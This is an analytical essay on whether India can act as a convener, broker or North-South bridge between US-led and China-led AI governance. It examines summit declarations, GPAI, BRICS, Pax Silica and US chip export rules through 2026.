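# Should India act as a bridge between the US-led and China-led AI governance blocs?

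## The two blocs and what India's government says it can do between them

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards and international agreements that states use to try to steer artificial intelligence. The United States and China dominate the technology, and each has drawn other governments towards its own policy. India has no company at the frontier, the level of the most capable models, but it has chaired or hosted a good share of the relevant meetings. Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris with President Emmanuel Macron of France in February 2025. India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and hosted the leaders of BRICS in September 2026. BRICS is a group of emerging economies with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa at its core.

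Britain began the AI summit series at Bletchley Park in 2023 with a narrow agenda, the risks of advanced AI. South Korea added innovation and inclusion in 2024, and France turned towards economic opportunity. India went further and put development first. Over the same period, Indian and foreign writers began calling India a bridge between the two blocs. Whether it should be one depends on what those blocs are and what India has offered to do.

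### What the two sides want

The United States wants other countries to run their AI on American technology. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made that case in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), he called American AI the gold standard and offered it to governments as a route to "strategic autonomy", a phrase India uses for its own foreign policy. Under the American AI Exports Program, a partner builds its services on American chips, cloud and models while keeping sensitive data inside its borders. Newer schemes would include a partner's leading AI firms in the package, send technologists abroad through the Peace Corps and provide export finance. Kratsios also said the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI. Yet the United States signed the New Delhi summit's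 non-binding AI Impact Declaration, after not signing the Paris statement a year earlier. Brookings infers that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation as long as it involves no binding rules or new institutions.

Four months later Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, warned that governments could waste large sums in the name of AI sovereignty by rebuilding technology that already exists, according to the news agency ANI in *US Warns on AI Sovereignty Costs, Hails India as Key Tech Ally* (2026). Although Kratsios promotes sovereignty and Helberg cautions against it, both men's advice leads buyers to build on American technology instead of copying it.

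Beijing gives governments and intergovernmental bodies a larger role. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from an Indian defence think tank, contrasts the American emphasis on innovation and competition with China's "state-led coordination". President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2026 China and 28 other states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a treaty body in Shanghai. According to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative. Chinese companies add a practical attraction,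 because several of them, including DeepSeek, publish the weights of their models (the numbers that training produces), so a developer in a poor country can download and run one without buying access from an American firm.

"Bloc" is a loose word for either group. The US and China both signed India's declaration. Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO and also co-chaired one of the New Delhi summit's seven working groups with the Netherlands. India belongs to BRICS with China and Russia, and it has joined Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on supply chains for chips, critical minerals and AI. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reports that India attended the coalition's June gathering in Washington. ISAS (2026), from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, describes India as positioned inside "overlapping networks". Some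 bodies do not include both sides, though. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental forum to which India belongs, has no Chinese member.

### Strategic autonomy

India's doctrine for such a division is strategic autonomy, which means working with rival powers issue by issue and allying with none of them. The doctrine descends from non-alignment, the Cold War policy under which Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, kept the country out of both the American and Soviet camps. India still took part in diplomacy between the camps. In 1953 it chaired the commission that took charge of Korean War prisoners who refused to go home, a task that needed the consent of both sides.

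The newer version puts less weight on staying out and more on working with several partners at once. A New York Times article from the week of the New Delhi summit, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way* (2026), says Modi's government made this change and that its senior officials speak of joining forces with whoever best fits India's interests. Foreign minister S. Jaishankar told a panel at the Munich Security Conference that India was "very much wedded to strategic autonomy". India signed the Pax Silica declaration in the week of the summit, and over the previous year it had struck trade deals with the European Union and Britain.

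In AI policy, the doctrine applies to the choice of suppliers. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, said before the summit that countries should adopt the technology with enough redundancy to avoid depending too heavily on "any one geography". This policy is meant to protect India's own freedom of action. It gives India reasons to keep talking to Washington and Beijing, but it does not commit India to reconciling them. Discussions of India as a bridge often confuse the two.

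### Three jobs under one word

A *convener* hosts or chairs a meeting and gets the parties to agree on a common text. A *broker* carries proposals between two rivals and wins concessions from them. In AI, a broker might take a Chinese complaint about export controls, which restrict which foreign buyers can receive advanced chips and models, to Washington and secure a change in the American position. A *North-South bridge* links the leading AI economies with developing countries, and it can work even when Washington and Beijing are not talking to each other.

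Brokering is the hardest of these. A convener can succeed with a vague text that requires no concessions, but a broker needs the trust of both rivals on a matter where at least one of them has to give something up. The North-South role requires know-how, models, money, or compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on) more than it requires trust.

### What officials have said

Modi's own speeches carry the most authority. In Paris on 11 February 2025, he called for collective work on governance and standards, then said that governance was not just about "managing risks and rivalries" but also about innovation and about access for the Global South, where compute, talent, data and money are scarcest. He did not say whose rivalries he meant, and the full text on PMINDIA, the prime minister's official website, does not mention rivalry again. The government's press release on the speech,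 PMINDIA's *AI is writing the code for humanity in this century*, paraphrases the line, keeping the risks but omitting the rivalries. Modi offered India's experience of building cheap digital public infrastructure (national systems for identity, payments and documents) for 1.4 billion people and of pooling computing power for its start-ups. He also recalled the consensus on responsible AI that India built as president of the G20 group of large economies, which supports its case as a convener.

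Modi told the New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026 that some countries and companies regard AI as a "strategic asset" to develop confidentially, but that India "thinks differently" and wants open code and AI as a "Global Common Good". The text, in PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), names neither the United States nor China. Since the leading American laboratories keep their best models closed and several Chinese ones publish theirs, a listener could take the remark as aimed more at the United States than at China. Either way, Modi was taking a position of his own, which is unusual for a would-be mediator. The only division of the world he described was between people who see fear in AI and people who see fortune in it. At the leaders' plenary that day, he asked for the Global South's priorities to be central to AI governance, according to PMINDIA's *PM's remarks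 in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

In CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank, Krishnan used the word "bridge" for links between India and other developing countries. Asked about dialogue among these countries, he replied that India already had agreements on digital infrastructure with many of them and would use the summit to "establish that bridge". The other bridges he mentioned were between start-ups and possible users. When his host asked which partners had helped to shape the agenda, he named France, the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan, along with countries of the Global South in general, but did not mention China. MP-IDSA lists thirteen co-chairs for the summit's working groups, and neither the United States nor China is among them.

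Jitin Prasada, the minister of state in the same ministry, similarly said at the summit that India aimed to be a technology partner for the Global South and the wider world, according to Lokmat Times' *AI not only for India but for the whole world* (2026). He had earlier told parliament that the summit should produce recommendations and not "immediate binding regulations", according to a statement released by the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025). That position on the form of governance is close to Washington's, but India's talk of AI as a common good sounds more like Beijing's.

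The government's most explicit claim is that India can act as a convener. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (Press Information Bureau, 2026), a government backgrounder dated 8 February, says the summit "positions India as a convenor and partner in global AI cooperation". IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw had argued along these lines since 2024, when he wrote in a foreword for GPAI (2024) that the consensus at its New Delhi meeting underscored India's leadership. China was not at that meeting.

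On 20 February 2026, a day before the summit closed, Vaishnaw told reporters that "all the major countries have already signed" and compared the number of signatories with the roughly 60 in Paris. At the same press conference, recorded in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), Randhir Jaiswal of the foreign ministry said that 20 world leaders, 45 ministerial-level delegations and 100 countries had attended. Both men measured success by attendance and signatures. Vaishnaw also said that others see India as a "trusted country", and he listed Europe, Australia, the United States and Southeast Asia. He did not list China, which is no surprise because he was talking about Pax Silica and chip supply chains, but India would need China's trust as well to act as a broker.

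Of these officials, Kirti Vardhan Singh, minister of state for external affairs, came closest to the language of mediation. He was speaking in Geneva on 7 July 2026 at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to all states that the General Assembly created in 2025. He said that humans, unlike machines, quarrel over borders, ideology and pride, and that "our divisions should not allow technology to outrun diplomacy". He urged delegates to choose "consensus over conflict". In the fullest quotations, published in The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*, Singh gave the task of reconciliation to the United Nations, which he called the right platform for consensus, and claimed no special part in it for India. His concrete demand concerned the North-South divide. He said the world must close "glaring capacity gaps" before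 developing countries can take a meaningful part in governance.

India's foreign ministry did not treat the Dialogue as a future regulator either. In a statement before the event, quoted in IANS's *MoS Kirti Vardhan Singh to lead Indian delegation at UN Global Dialogue* (2026), the ministry described governance that would "complement" international, regional and national efforts.

| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Convener | Broker | North-South bridge |
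|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Vaishnaw | GPAI meeting, New Delhi | Yes | No | No |
| 11 Feb 2025 | Modi | Paris summit | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 Dec 2025 | Krishnan | CSIS event | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 Feb 2026 | Press Information Bureau | Summit backgrounder | Yes | No | Yes |
| 16 Feb 2026 | Prasada | New Delhi summit | No | No | Yes |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Modi | New Delhi summit | Yes | No | Yes |
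| 20 Feb 2026 | Vaishnaw and Jaiswal | Press conference | Yes | No | No |
| 7 July 2026 | Singh | UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | No | No | Yes |

### Where the broker claim comes from

No official offers in any of these statements to broker between Washington and Beijing. The idea comes from outside the government, where it is rarer than one might expect. The New York Times headline described India as trying "to find a way between the US and China", which means choosing its own course rather than mediating, and the analysts in the article describe a third option for countries that lack AI giants of their own. Other writers who say "bridge" mostly mean one between North and South. *India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability*, from the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, puts India between advanced AI economies and the Global South. ORF America's *Impact, Development, and Deployment*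 puts it between the countries that make the technology and the societies that stand to gain most from applying it. In NFAPost's interview with Krishnan, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, the journalist used the words "bridge" and "convener", while Krishnan spoke of giving Global South perspectives a structured platform.

India could be mediating privately without saying so. Governments that mediate often keep quiet about it, since publicity can embarrass the side that gives ground. But critics who fault India for failing to bring the two powers together are holding it to a promise these officials did not make.

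Over more than two years, officials from the prime minister's office and two ministries asked for much the same things, which is decent evidence of intent. They want India to host, to speak for developing countries and to supply them. ISAS reads the strategy similarly but adds that India also wants to attract investment and to shape norms without committing to a binding global regime, two motives that ministers mention less readily in Geneva.

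India's own speeches cannot establish whether either power accepts it in any of these roles. Helberg called India a vital ally, and during the summit the US delegation presented it as a key partner in a plan to spread American AI among allies, according to The Tribune's *US says India central to ‘AI sovereignty’ vision*. Being accepted as a US partner could well make China warier of India as a go-between. China also wants the North-South role for itself. The day before Singh spoke in Geneva, China's ambassador there, Jia Guide, addressed the same meeting on the theme of "Bridging AI Divides", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”* (2026), and ten days later Beijing had a treaty organisation with 29 founding members through which to pursue that role.

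## What came of the meetings India chaired

Indian officials cite attendance and signatures as evidence of their success as a convener, but those numbers don't show whether anyone conceded anything. Since 2023 India has chaired or co-chaired five rounds of talks that dealt with AI: the G20 that year, GPAI in 2023 and 2024, the Paris summit in 2025, and the AI Impact Summit and BRICS in 2026. The useful questions about each are whether the United States and China both took part, what each signed, whether the text went beyond what each had already accepted, and what followed. The comparison with earlier positions matters most for any claim that India is a broker, because a government that signs only what it had already accepted has made no concession.

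### The G20 in 2023

India held the G20 presidency in 2023. The United States and China are both members, and both accepted the leaders' declaration in New Delhi that September. In its paragraph on AI, reproduced by the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, the leaders promised to use the technology for the public good "in a responsible, inclusive and human-centric manner". They listed issues to address, including transparency, human oversight, bias and privacy, and agreed to "work together to promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". They also reaffirmed the G20's 2019 AI Principles, chose a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" and promised to promote responsible AI for the UN's development goals.

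Much of the paragraph came from the 2019 principles, which drew on an earlier set from the OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich democracies. The US and China had therefore both accepted its core before India took the chair. The promise of further discussions committed nobody to a result. Still, an American president accepted the words "international governance for AI" in 2023, and by 2026 Kratsios was rejecting global governance outright. India hosted both meetings, so the change was in the US position.

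India more clearly influenced the passages about digital public infrastructure. The leaders welcomed its plan for a shared repository of such systems, but only took note of its proposed One Future Alliance, which would help poorer countries build and pay for them. Taking note of a proposal is weaker than welcoming it in diplomatic drafting.

Daily Excelsior's *G20 New Delhi Declaration* recounts how India secured consensus on the declaration while members disagreed over the war in Ukraine. This was the harder achievement, and it is good evidence of India's skill as a convener, though the disagreement was about the war and not AI.

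### GPAI, without China

When GPAI began in June 2020, with India and the United States among its founders, The Quint's *India Joins US, EU in Global AI Group* presented it as a counter to China. Because China has never joined, India's record as chair can show whether India can get developing countries' concerns onto the agenda of a group of mostly rich democracies, but not whether it can bring the US and China together.

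GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi in December 2023, shortly before India took over from Japan as lead chair. The 29 members, including the United States, unanimously adopted a declaration, according to Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration*. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), they supported India's plan for fairer access to computing power, datasets and algorithms, made agriculture a new theme, and promised to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity".

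Seven months later the ministers met in New Delhi again, with India now chairing, and announced an "integrated partnership" with the OECD. The declaration from GPAI (2024) kept the GPAI name but merged the two bodies' expert groups and based the partnership on the OECD's AI recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of independence. The terms were still decent for India, which is not an OECD member, because all members take part on an equal footing and choose new members and work priorities by consensus.

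The merger has lasted. Ministers meeting in Belgrade in December 2024 commended India's leadership in their declaration, GPAI (2024). GPAI (2026) records that ministers praised the partnership as a success when Malta and Saudi Arabia joined. The merger has done less to broaden membership. Before Malta and Saudi Arabia joined, the OECD counted 44 members, of which only Argentina, Brazil, India, Serbia, Senegal and Singapore belonged to neither the OECD nor the EU. Senegal was the only African member. Applicants must adhere to the OECD recommendation and pay €20,000 a year, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. These conditions do not exclude China by name, but any member could block it under the consensus rule.

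### Paris, where the United States did not sign

India co-chaired the Paris summit of February 2025, but France hosted it and did more to run it. China signed the closing statement, whose title promised "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States refused. Vice President J.D. Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. China was more enthusiastic. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, says that a Chinese AI safety association made a prominent debut at the Paris summit.

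The United States did not sign the Paris statement, even though the statement was non-binding and India co-chaired the meeting. A year later, it signed the New Delhi statement, which was also non-binding.

### New Delhi, where both signed

The AI Impact Summit drew 300,000 people, and Brookings judged it more of a trade show than a policy conference. The summit's diplomatic outcome was the AI Impact Declaration, which has seven pillars that India calls chakras. *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes the voluntary work under each pillar.

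| Pillar | Voluntary initiative |
|---|---|
| Human capital | Guiding principles on reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging lessons on adoption |
| Trustworthy AI | Trusted AI Commons, a store of technical resources and good practice |
| Energy efficiency | Guiding principles and a playbook on resilient infrastructure |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
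| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for sharing and copying uses that work |

Several of these could be useful to a developing country if governments and companies fund and staff them, but the declaration does not oblige anyone to do so. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, adds that the declaration sidesteps the concentration of computing power, data and expertise in a few economies and companies.

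IAPS traces most of the wording to past UN resolutions and notes that frontier AI does not appear. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote, one led by the United States and the other by China. So the two governments had already accepted each other's general language on AI without an Indian chair.

India separately announced that frontier developers had agreed to publish anonymised findings about how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. These pledges are useful to the Global South but milder than the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, which included setting limits on intolerable risk. Several companies have yet to publish the safety frameworks they promised there.

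On 21 February, the state broadcaster News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had signed the declaration. Some reports, including Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), misstated this as 88 countries. The total comprised 86 countries and two organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Endorsements over the following weeks raised the total to 91, the figure in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

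China signed but sent a modest team. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led the delegation, whereas a vice premier had led the one in Paris. IAPS describes the New Delhi delegation as smaller, with fewer speeches and announcements. The summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday, which may explain part of the drop, and reports beforehand suggested that China meant to observe and learn. Chen used his remarks to promote Xi's governance initiative and the coming World AI Conference in Shanghai. The American team was also lower-ranking than in Paris, with Kratsios in place of the vice president, but it brought several new export schemes. As far as public accounts show, neither power used the summit to negotiate with the other.

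### Why Washington signed

The US signature is the closest thing to a concession in any of the five cases, because it came a year after a refusal. Indian diplomacy may have won it, but the drafters may also have cut the text until the United States had little left to object to.

There is decent evidence that the summit's declaration was trimmed. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the advisory firm DGA Group, reports that the final text omits "inclusivity" and that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" was renamed. India had called two of the summit's working groups "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" and "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration's pillars use "access" instead of "inclusion" and "secure" instead of "safe". The statement that Washington refused in Paris had inclusion in its title, and Vance had mocked safety there. The signatories also endorsed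 "industry-led voluntary measures" on security, a phrase that suits the American position well.

None of this proves that American officials asked for the edits. DGA Group treats them as signs of unresolved disagreement and does not attribute them to Washington. India could have made them in anticipation of American objections, or for its own reasons, since its ministers also disliked binding rules.

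The case that diplomacy explains the US signature rests on relations between the US and India. Nolan describes a marked warming after friction over India's purchases of Russian oil, and India signed up to Pax Silica during the summit. The US administration wanted to sell India chips and cloud services, so it had a reason not to embarrass its host. It had also withdrawn from several multilateral bodies, so it was unusual for it to sign any document with 90 other signatories. The declaration came out late on Saturday, a day after most people expected it. The delay may reflect last-minute bargaining or, equally, a wait for more signatures.

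The two explanations overlap, because a host's diplomacy includes choosing which words to drop. But the wording probably explains more, since India also co-chaired in Paris, where the United States refused to sign. Good relations gave Washington a reason to look for a text it could sign, and the edits made that easy. If so, India was a competent convener. It did not act as a broker, because the declaration contains nothing the United States disliked but was persuaded to accept.

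The edits had drawbacks for others. DGA Group reports that the EU supported only some of the provisions. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people in the corridors discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but these subjects "didn't make it to the official outcome".

### BRICS and Xi's open-source proposal

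China belongs to BRICS and the United States does not, while the reverse is true of GPAI. Xi came to New Delhi for the September 2026 BRICS summit, and the leaders adopted a joint declaration on 12 September (People's Daily Online, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, 2026).

According to Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026), the leaders called for better access to AI resources, trustworthy technology and more efficient use of energy. They asked for fair payment to rights holders, including where developers train AI on their work, and warned about the misuse of cultural heritage that datasets represent poorly. They also welcomed an Indian initiative for a task force on growth and development. On governance, they committed to carrying out a statement that BRICS leaders had adopted in Brazil in July 2025. According to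 D'Auria's summary for the Brazilian chairmanship, that statement asserted every country's right to develop and benefit from AI. The Delhi Declaration therefore mostly continues the Brazilian text.

The leaders also congratulated India on the AI Impact Summit and acknowledged the World AI Conference in Shanghai, so neither India nor China had to accept the other's event as the main forum. India remained outside China's WAICO.

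Xi had more specific plans. On the summit's first day he proposed an initiative on AI and "new industrialisation" (Hindustan Times, *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics*, 2026). On the second day he presented five more proposals and put AI first. According to *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, China would lead in setting up a BRICS open-source AI community (some translations say "zone"), support joint work on large language models, run training courses and build an open ecosystem. A separate proposal covered a shared cloud platform.

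The BRICS declaration includes no such community. AIthropology Lab's *Abierto no significa compartido* (2026), a Spanish-language commentary, concludes that China is proposing an architecture while BRICS as a whole shares only an orientation. That describes the two texts fairly, but it does not show that India blocked the idea. The leaders adopted their declaration on Saturday, and Xi announced the community on Sunday. Chinese diplomats may have raised the idea with other members earlier, or Xi may have preferred to present it as a Chinese gift that needed no one's consent.

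India did not turn the proposal into a joint project, although Modi had called for open code in February. Deng reports that the Indian press was divided. The Indian Express saw the proposal as an alternative to American proprietary systems, while The Times of India raised worries about security and dependence. Follow-up will depend largely on China, which chairs BRICS in 2027 and hosts the next summit. So far, the result has mainly been more agreement in principle. In October, representatives of the BRICS parliaments backed fair access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026).

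### How far five cases can go

| Meeting | Both powers took part? | Who signed | Beyond earlier positions? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20, 2023 | Yes | Both | Barely; 2019 principles plus a promise of more talks | GPAI ministers cited the text that December |
| GPAI, 2023–24 | No, China is not a member | United States | Yes, the merger with the OECD's work | The merger survives, with two new members in 2026 |
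| Paris, 2025 | Yes | China only | No common text between the two | India hosted the next summit |
| AI Impact Summit, 2026 | Yes, with a small Chinese team | Both | Little; mostly language from UN resolutions | Voluntary initiatives; next summit in Geneva in 2027 |
| BRICS, 2026 | No, the United States is not a member | China | Little; mostly continues the 2025 statement | China takes the chair in 2027 |

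The United States and China both took part in three of the five meetings and signed the same text at two. This shows that India can chair a meeting whose outcome both countries accept, and that it can do so in the same year as it chairs a group that does not include the United States, without either country staying away.

The US and Chinese signatures on a declaration from a meeting India chaired are not enough to show that India made the difference, because we don't know what another host would have obtained from the same governments at the same time. In the nearest comparison, Britain, a close American ally, got both countries to sign a declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023 that dealt directly with the dangers of frontier models. A host evidently does not need to stand between the two blocs to get both to sign.

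The G20 presidency and the BRICS chair rotate among members, so India's turns in them are also weak evidence that the US or China trusts it. A final text is a poor record of mediation, since private messages between the two governments would probably not appear in it.

The 2027 Geneva summit will offer a better comparison for judging India's role. If the United States and China both sign a similar text under a Swiss host, India's part in the New Delhi result will look smaller. If the United States refuses wording close to what it accepted in New Delhi, the case for Indian diplomacy will be stronger.

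## India's technology ties with the United States and China

A government's memberships, purchases and bans are better evidence of where it stands than its speeches, because each requires giving something up. But Indian firms buy American chips mainly because they are the best on sale and Chinese makers have few to spare, so those purchases don't show that India has sided with the United States.

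### American chip rules

In January 2025, its last month in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers by how freely they could buy advanced AI chips. The closest American allies were in the top tier and India was in the second, where buyers would need licences, according to Bhandari's *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026), a commentary for the think tank Carnegie India. Some Indians feared a national ceiling of 50,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. The rule would have limited India's supply of GPUs but not ended it. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) lists four ways to buy them: an authorisation for Indian companies to import a capped number for their data centres, one-time licences counted against a country limit, exemptions for small deployments,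 and a more general authorisation.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but had no replacement ready. According to Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits of U.S.-India Tech Cooperation*, officials then reviewed licences one by one without published criteria, and approvals that used to take weeks took months. These complaints about licensing came from semiconductor industry associations, so they are weak evidence of how long Indian buyers in particular waited. Chips were still reaching India. Sunil Gupta, head of the Indian cloud company Yotta, said in Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026) that the country was importing 20,000 to 25,000 high-end GPUs a year, worth about $2 billion.

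By July 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, had reportedly drawn up a list of approved customers in parts of Asia to stop smuggling to China. The checks centred on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. *New rules of AI chip access* (Singal, 2026) cites analysts who said that Indian start-ups could face delays and paperwork, but that the government's own AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, would probably be little affected.

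The Commerce Department's next rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The department chose these countries because it saw a high risk of chips being diverted from them. India's absence from the list is therefore mainly a judgement about smuggling rather than a reward for closeness to Washington, since Singapore is on the list despite being a founding signatory of Pax Silica.

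More important for India, the rule also requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that the seller knows will provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The US government also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. An Indian data-centre owner therefore can't freely rent a large cluster to a Chinese AI developer, even if the Indian government approves.

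The department released the rule just as President Trump was leaving for a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Trump often makes technology threats before such meetings. Rules that bind Indian companies may therefore depend partly on the timing of US-China talks in which India does not take part.

### Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Partnership

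The Pax Silica coalition began on 12 December 2025 without India. In January the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, said India would be invited, and India signed on 20 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit. India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, took part in the ceremony with Gor and Jacob Helberg. Bhandari describes the invitation as a reversal of American policy, because the Diffusion Rule had limited India to licensed purchases, while the coalition offered trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology.

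The declaration is non-binding and does not name China. In the text, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces in full, the signatories say they will

- "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology;
- cooperate on investment security and take "complementary actions as appropriate" against other countries' non-market practices;
- coordinate enforcement of their own policies to protect sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern";
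- seek to build and use only trusted networks and data centres, free from those countries' control.

The last of these requires the most from India. Read strictly, it would rule out Chinese-controlled data centres and network equipment, most of which India was already keeping out for its own reasons. It is less clear whether it covers a Chinese AI model that an Indian company has downloaded and runs on its own machines.

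India is one of many signatories to Pax Silica. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, counts 25 by August 2026. The European Union signed in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Kazakhstan and Qatar as members. However, India's World's *India Joins Pax Silica* calls India the coalition's first developing country. It also warns that members might later adopt export controls or technology-sharing conditions that would complicate India's ties with countries outside the coalition.

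India signed a second text that day, a joint statement with the United States on an AI Opportunity Partnership. It is better evidence of a tilt towards the United States than Pax Silica because its language is warmer. In the full text, published as Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), the two governments warn that a "failure to lead" in AI would put "the free world" at risk. They want an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation" and plan to cooperate on data centres, processors and AI models. Most of the verbs are noncommittal ("plan", "seek", "endeavor"). In the firmest promise, both sides "pledge to adopt and mainstream" regulation that favours innovation and investment.

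A later statement of the same name, open to many countries, is more restrained. In the version on the Japanese foreign ministry's website, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories want an approach that merely "promotes" entrepreneurship, and "fair competition" replaces the Indian text's "free enterprise". So India signed wording closer to the Trump administration's style than the wording offered to the larger group. India signed a day after Modi told the summit that AI should be a "Global Common Good".

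India had practical reasons to sign. ISAS argues that Washington sees India's engineers, data and market as indispensable to its plan to export American AI, which gave New Delhi bargaining power. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) treats the signing as a reset in relations after disputes over tariffs and Russian oil.

### The June 2026 cut-off

Less than four months later, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American AI developer, to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then withdrew both models worldwide without warning, according to Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*. The order was not aimed at India, but Indian users lost access too, despite India's Pax Silica membership and the promise of access.

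Krishnan objected on 25 June, at the coalition's second summit in Washington, saying "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" if India was to build these models into public services. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Americans had explained how they would make sure access was not an issue "for trusted partners". He gave Seth a slightly different account, saying that technology "once it is provided, will not be cut off" and adding, "I think that was an assurance."

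Each version of the assurance leaves Washington considerable discretion. Washington can decide who counts as a trusted partner, and a promise about technology already provided does not cover later models. Krishnan himself said the Americans were considering a review of models before release. In ANI's *US-India AI Talks* (2026), Helberg did not repeat the assurance. He said the talks were too sensitive to discuss publicly and promised a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models safely. According to the public record, the promise to India was spoken, and only India's own official has described it.

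Access returned on 1 July. This does not show that India's complaint helped, because American customers had also lost the models and the US government had its own reasons to end the ban.

The episode strengthened the argument for Indian models. On 30 June government sources told ANI that India was supporting domestic models to achieve strategic autonomy. By early December India had unveiled Chariot-1, the first set of models from the IndiaAI Mission's effort to build its own. In a Global Times commentary, *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?*, Lan (2026) calls the release a milestone. Just Security reports that Indian defence technology firms are also writing software that can run on older or domestic chips, so that an American licensing delay does not stop their work.

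### Why Rhodium Group says India cannot be neutral

The most direct challenge to India's claim of strategic autonomy is *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, a report by Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon that the research firm Rhodium Group published on 27 October 2026. It concludes that India "cannot be neutral in this geopolitical climate". Its argument starts with data centres in India, to which companies committed more than $300 billion over the previous year, drawn by a 20-year tax holiday and by state concessions on land, power and duties. Mumbai is the second-cheapest big data-centre hub to build in, after Shanghai. Rhodium Group expects operating capacity to at least triple in three years, and more optimistic forecasts predict sixfold growth.

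Much of India's existing compute is idle even at subsidised prices, so the new data centres will mostly serve foreign cloud companies. The United States has more demand for compute than its own capacity can meet, and it wants to place American AI in other countries before China can offer a complete alternative. India's IT services companies could install American systems for clients around the world, including in developing countries where US firms have little reach. Tiwari and Goujon therefore don't believe that India can stay out of the contest between the United States and China while it hosts foreign computing, runs foreign models and sells the installation of foreign AI.

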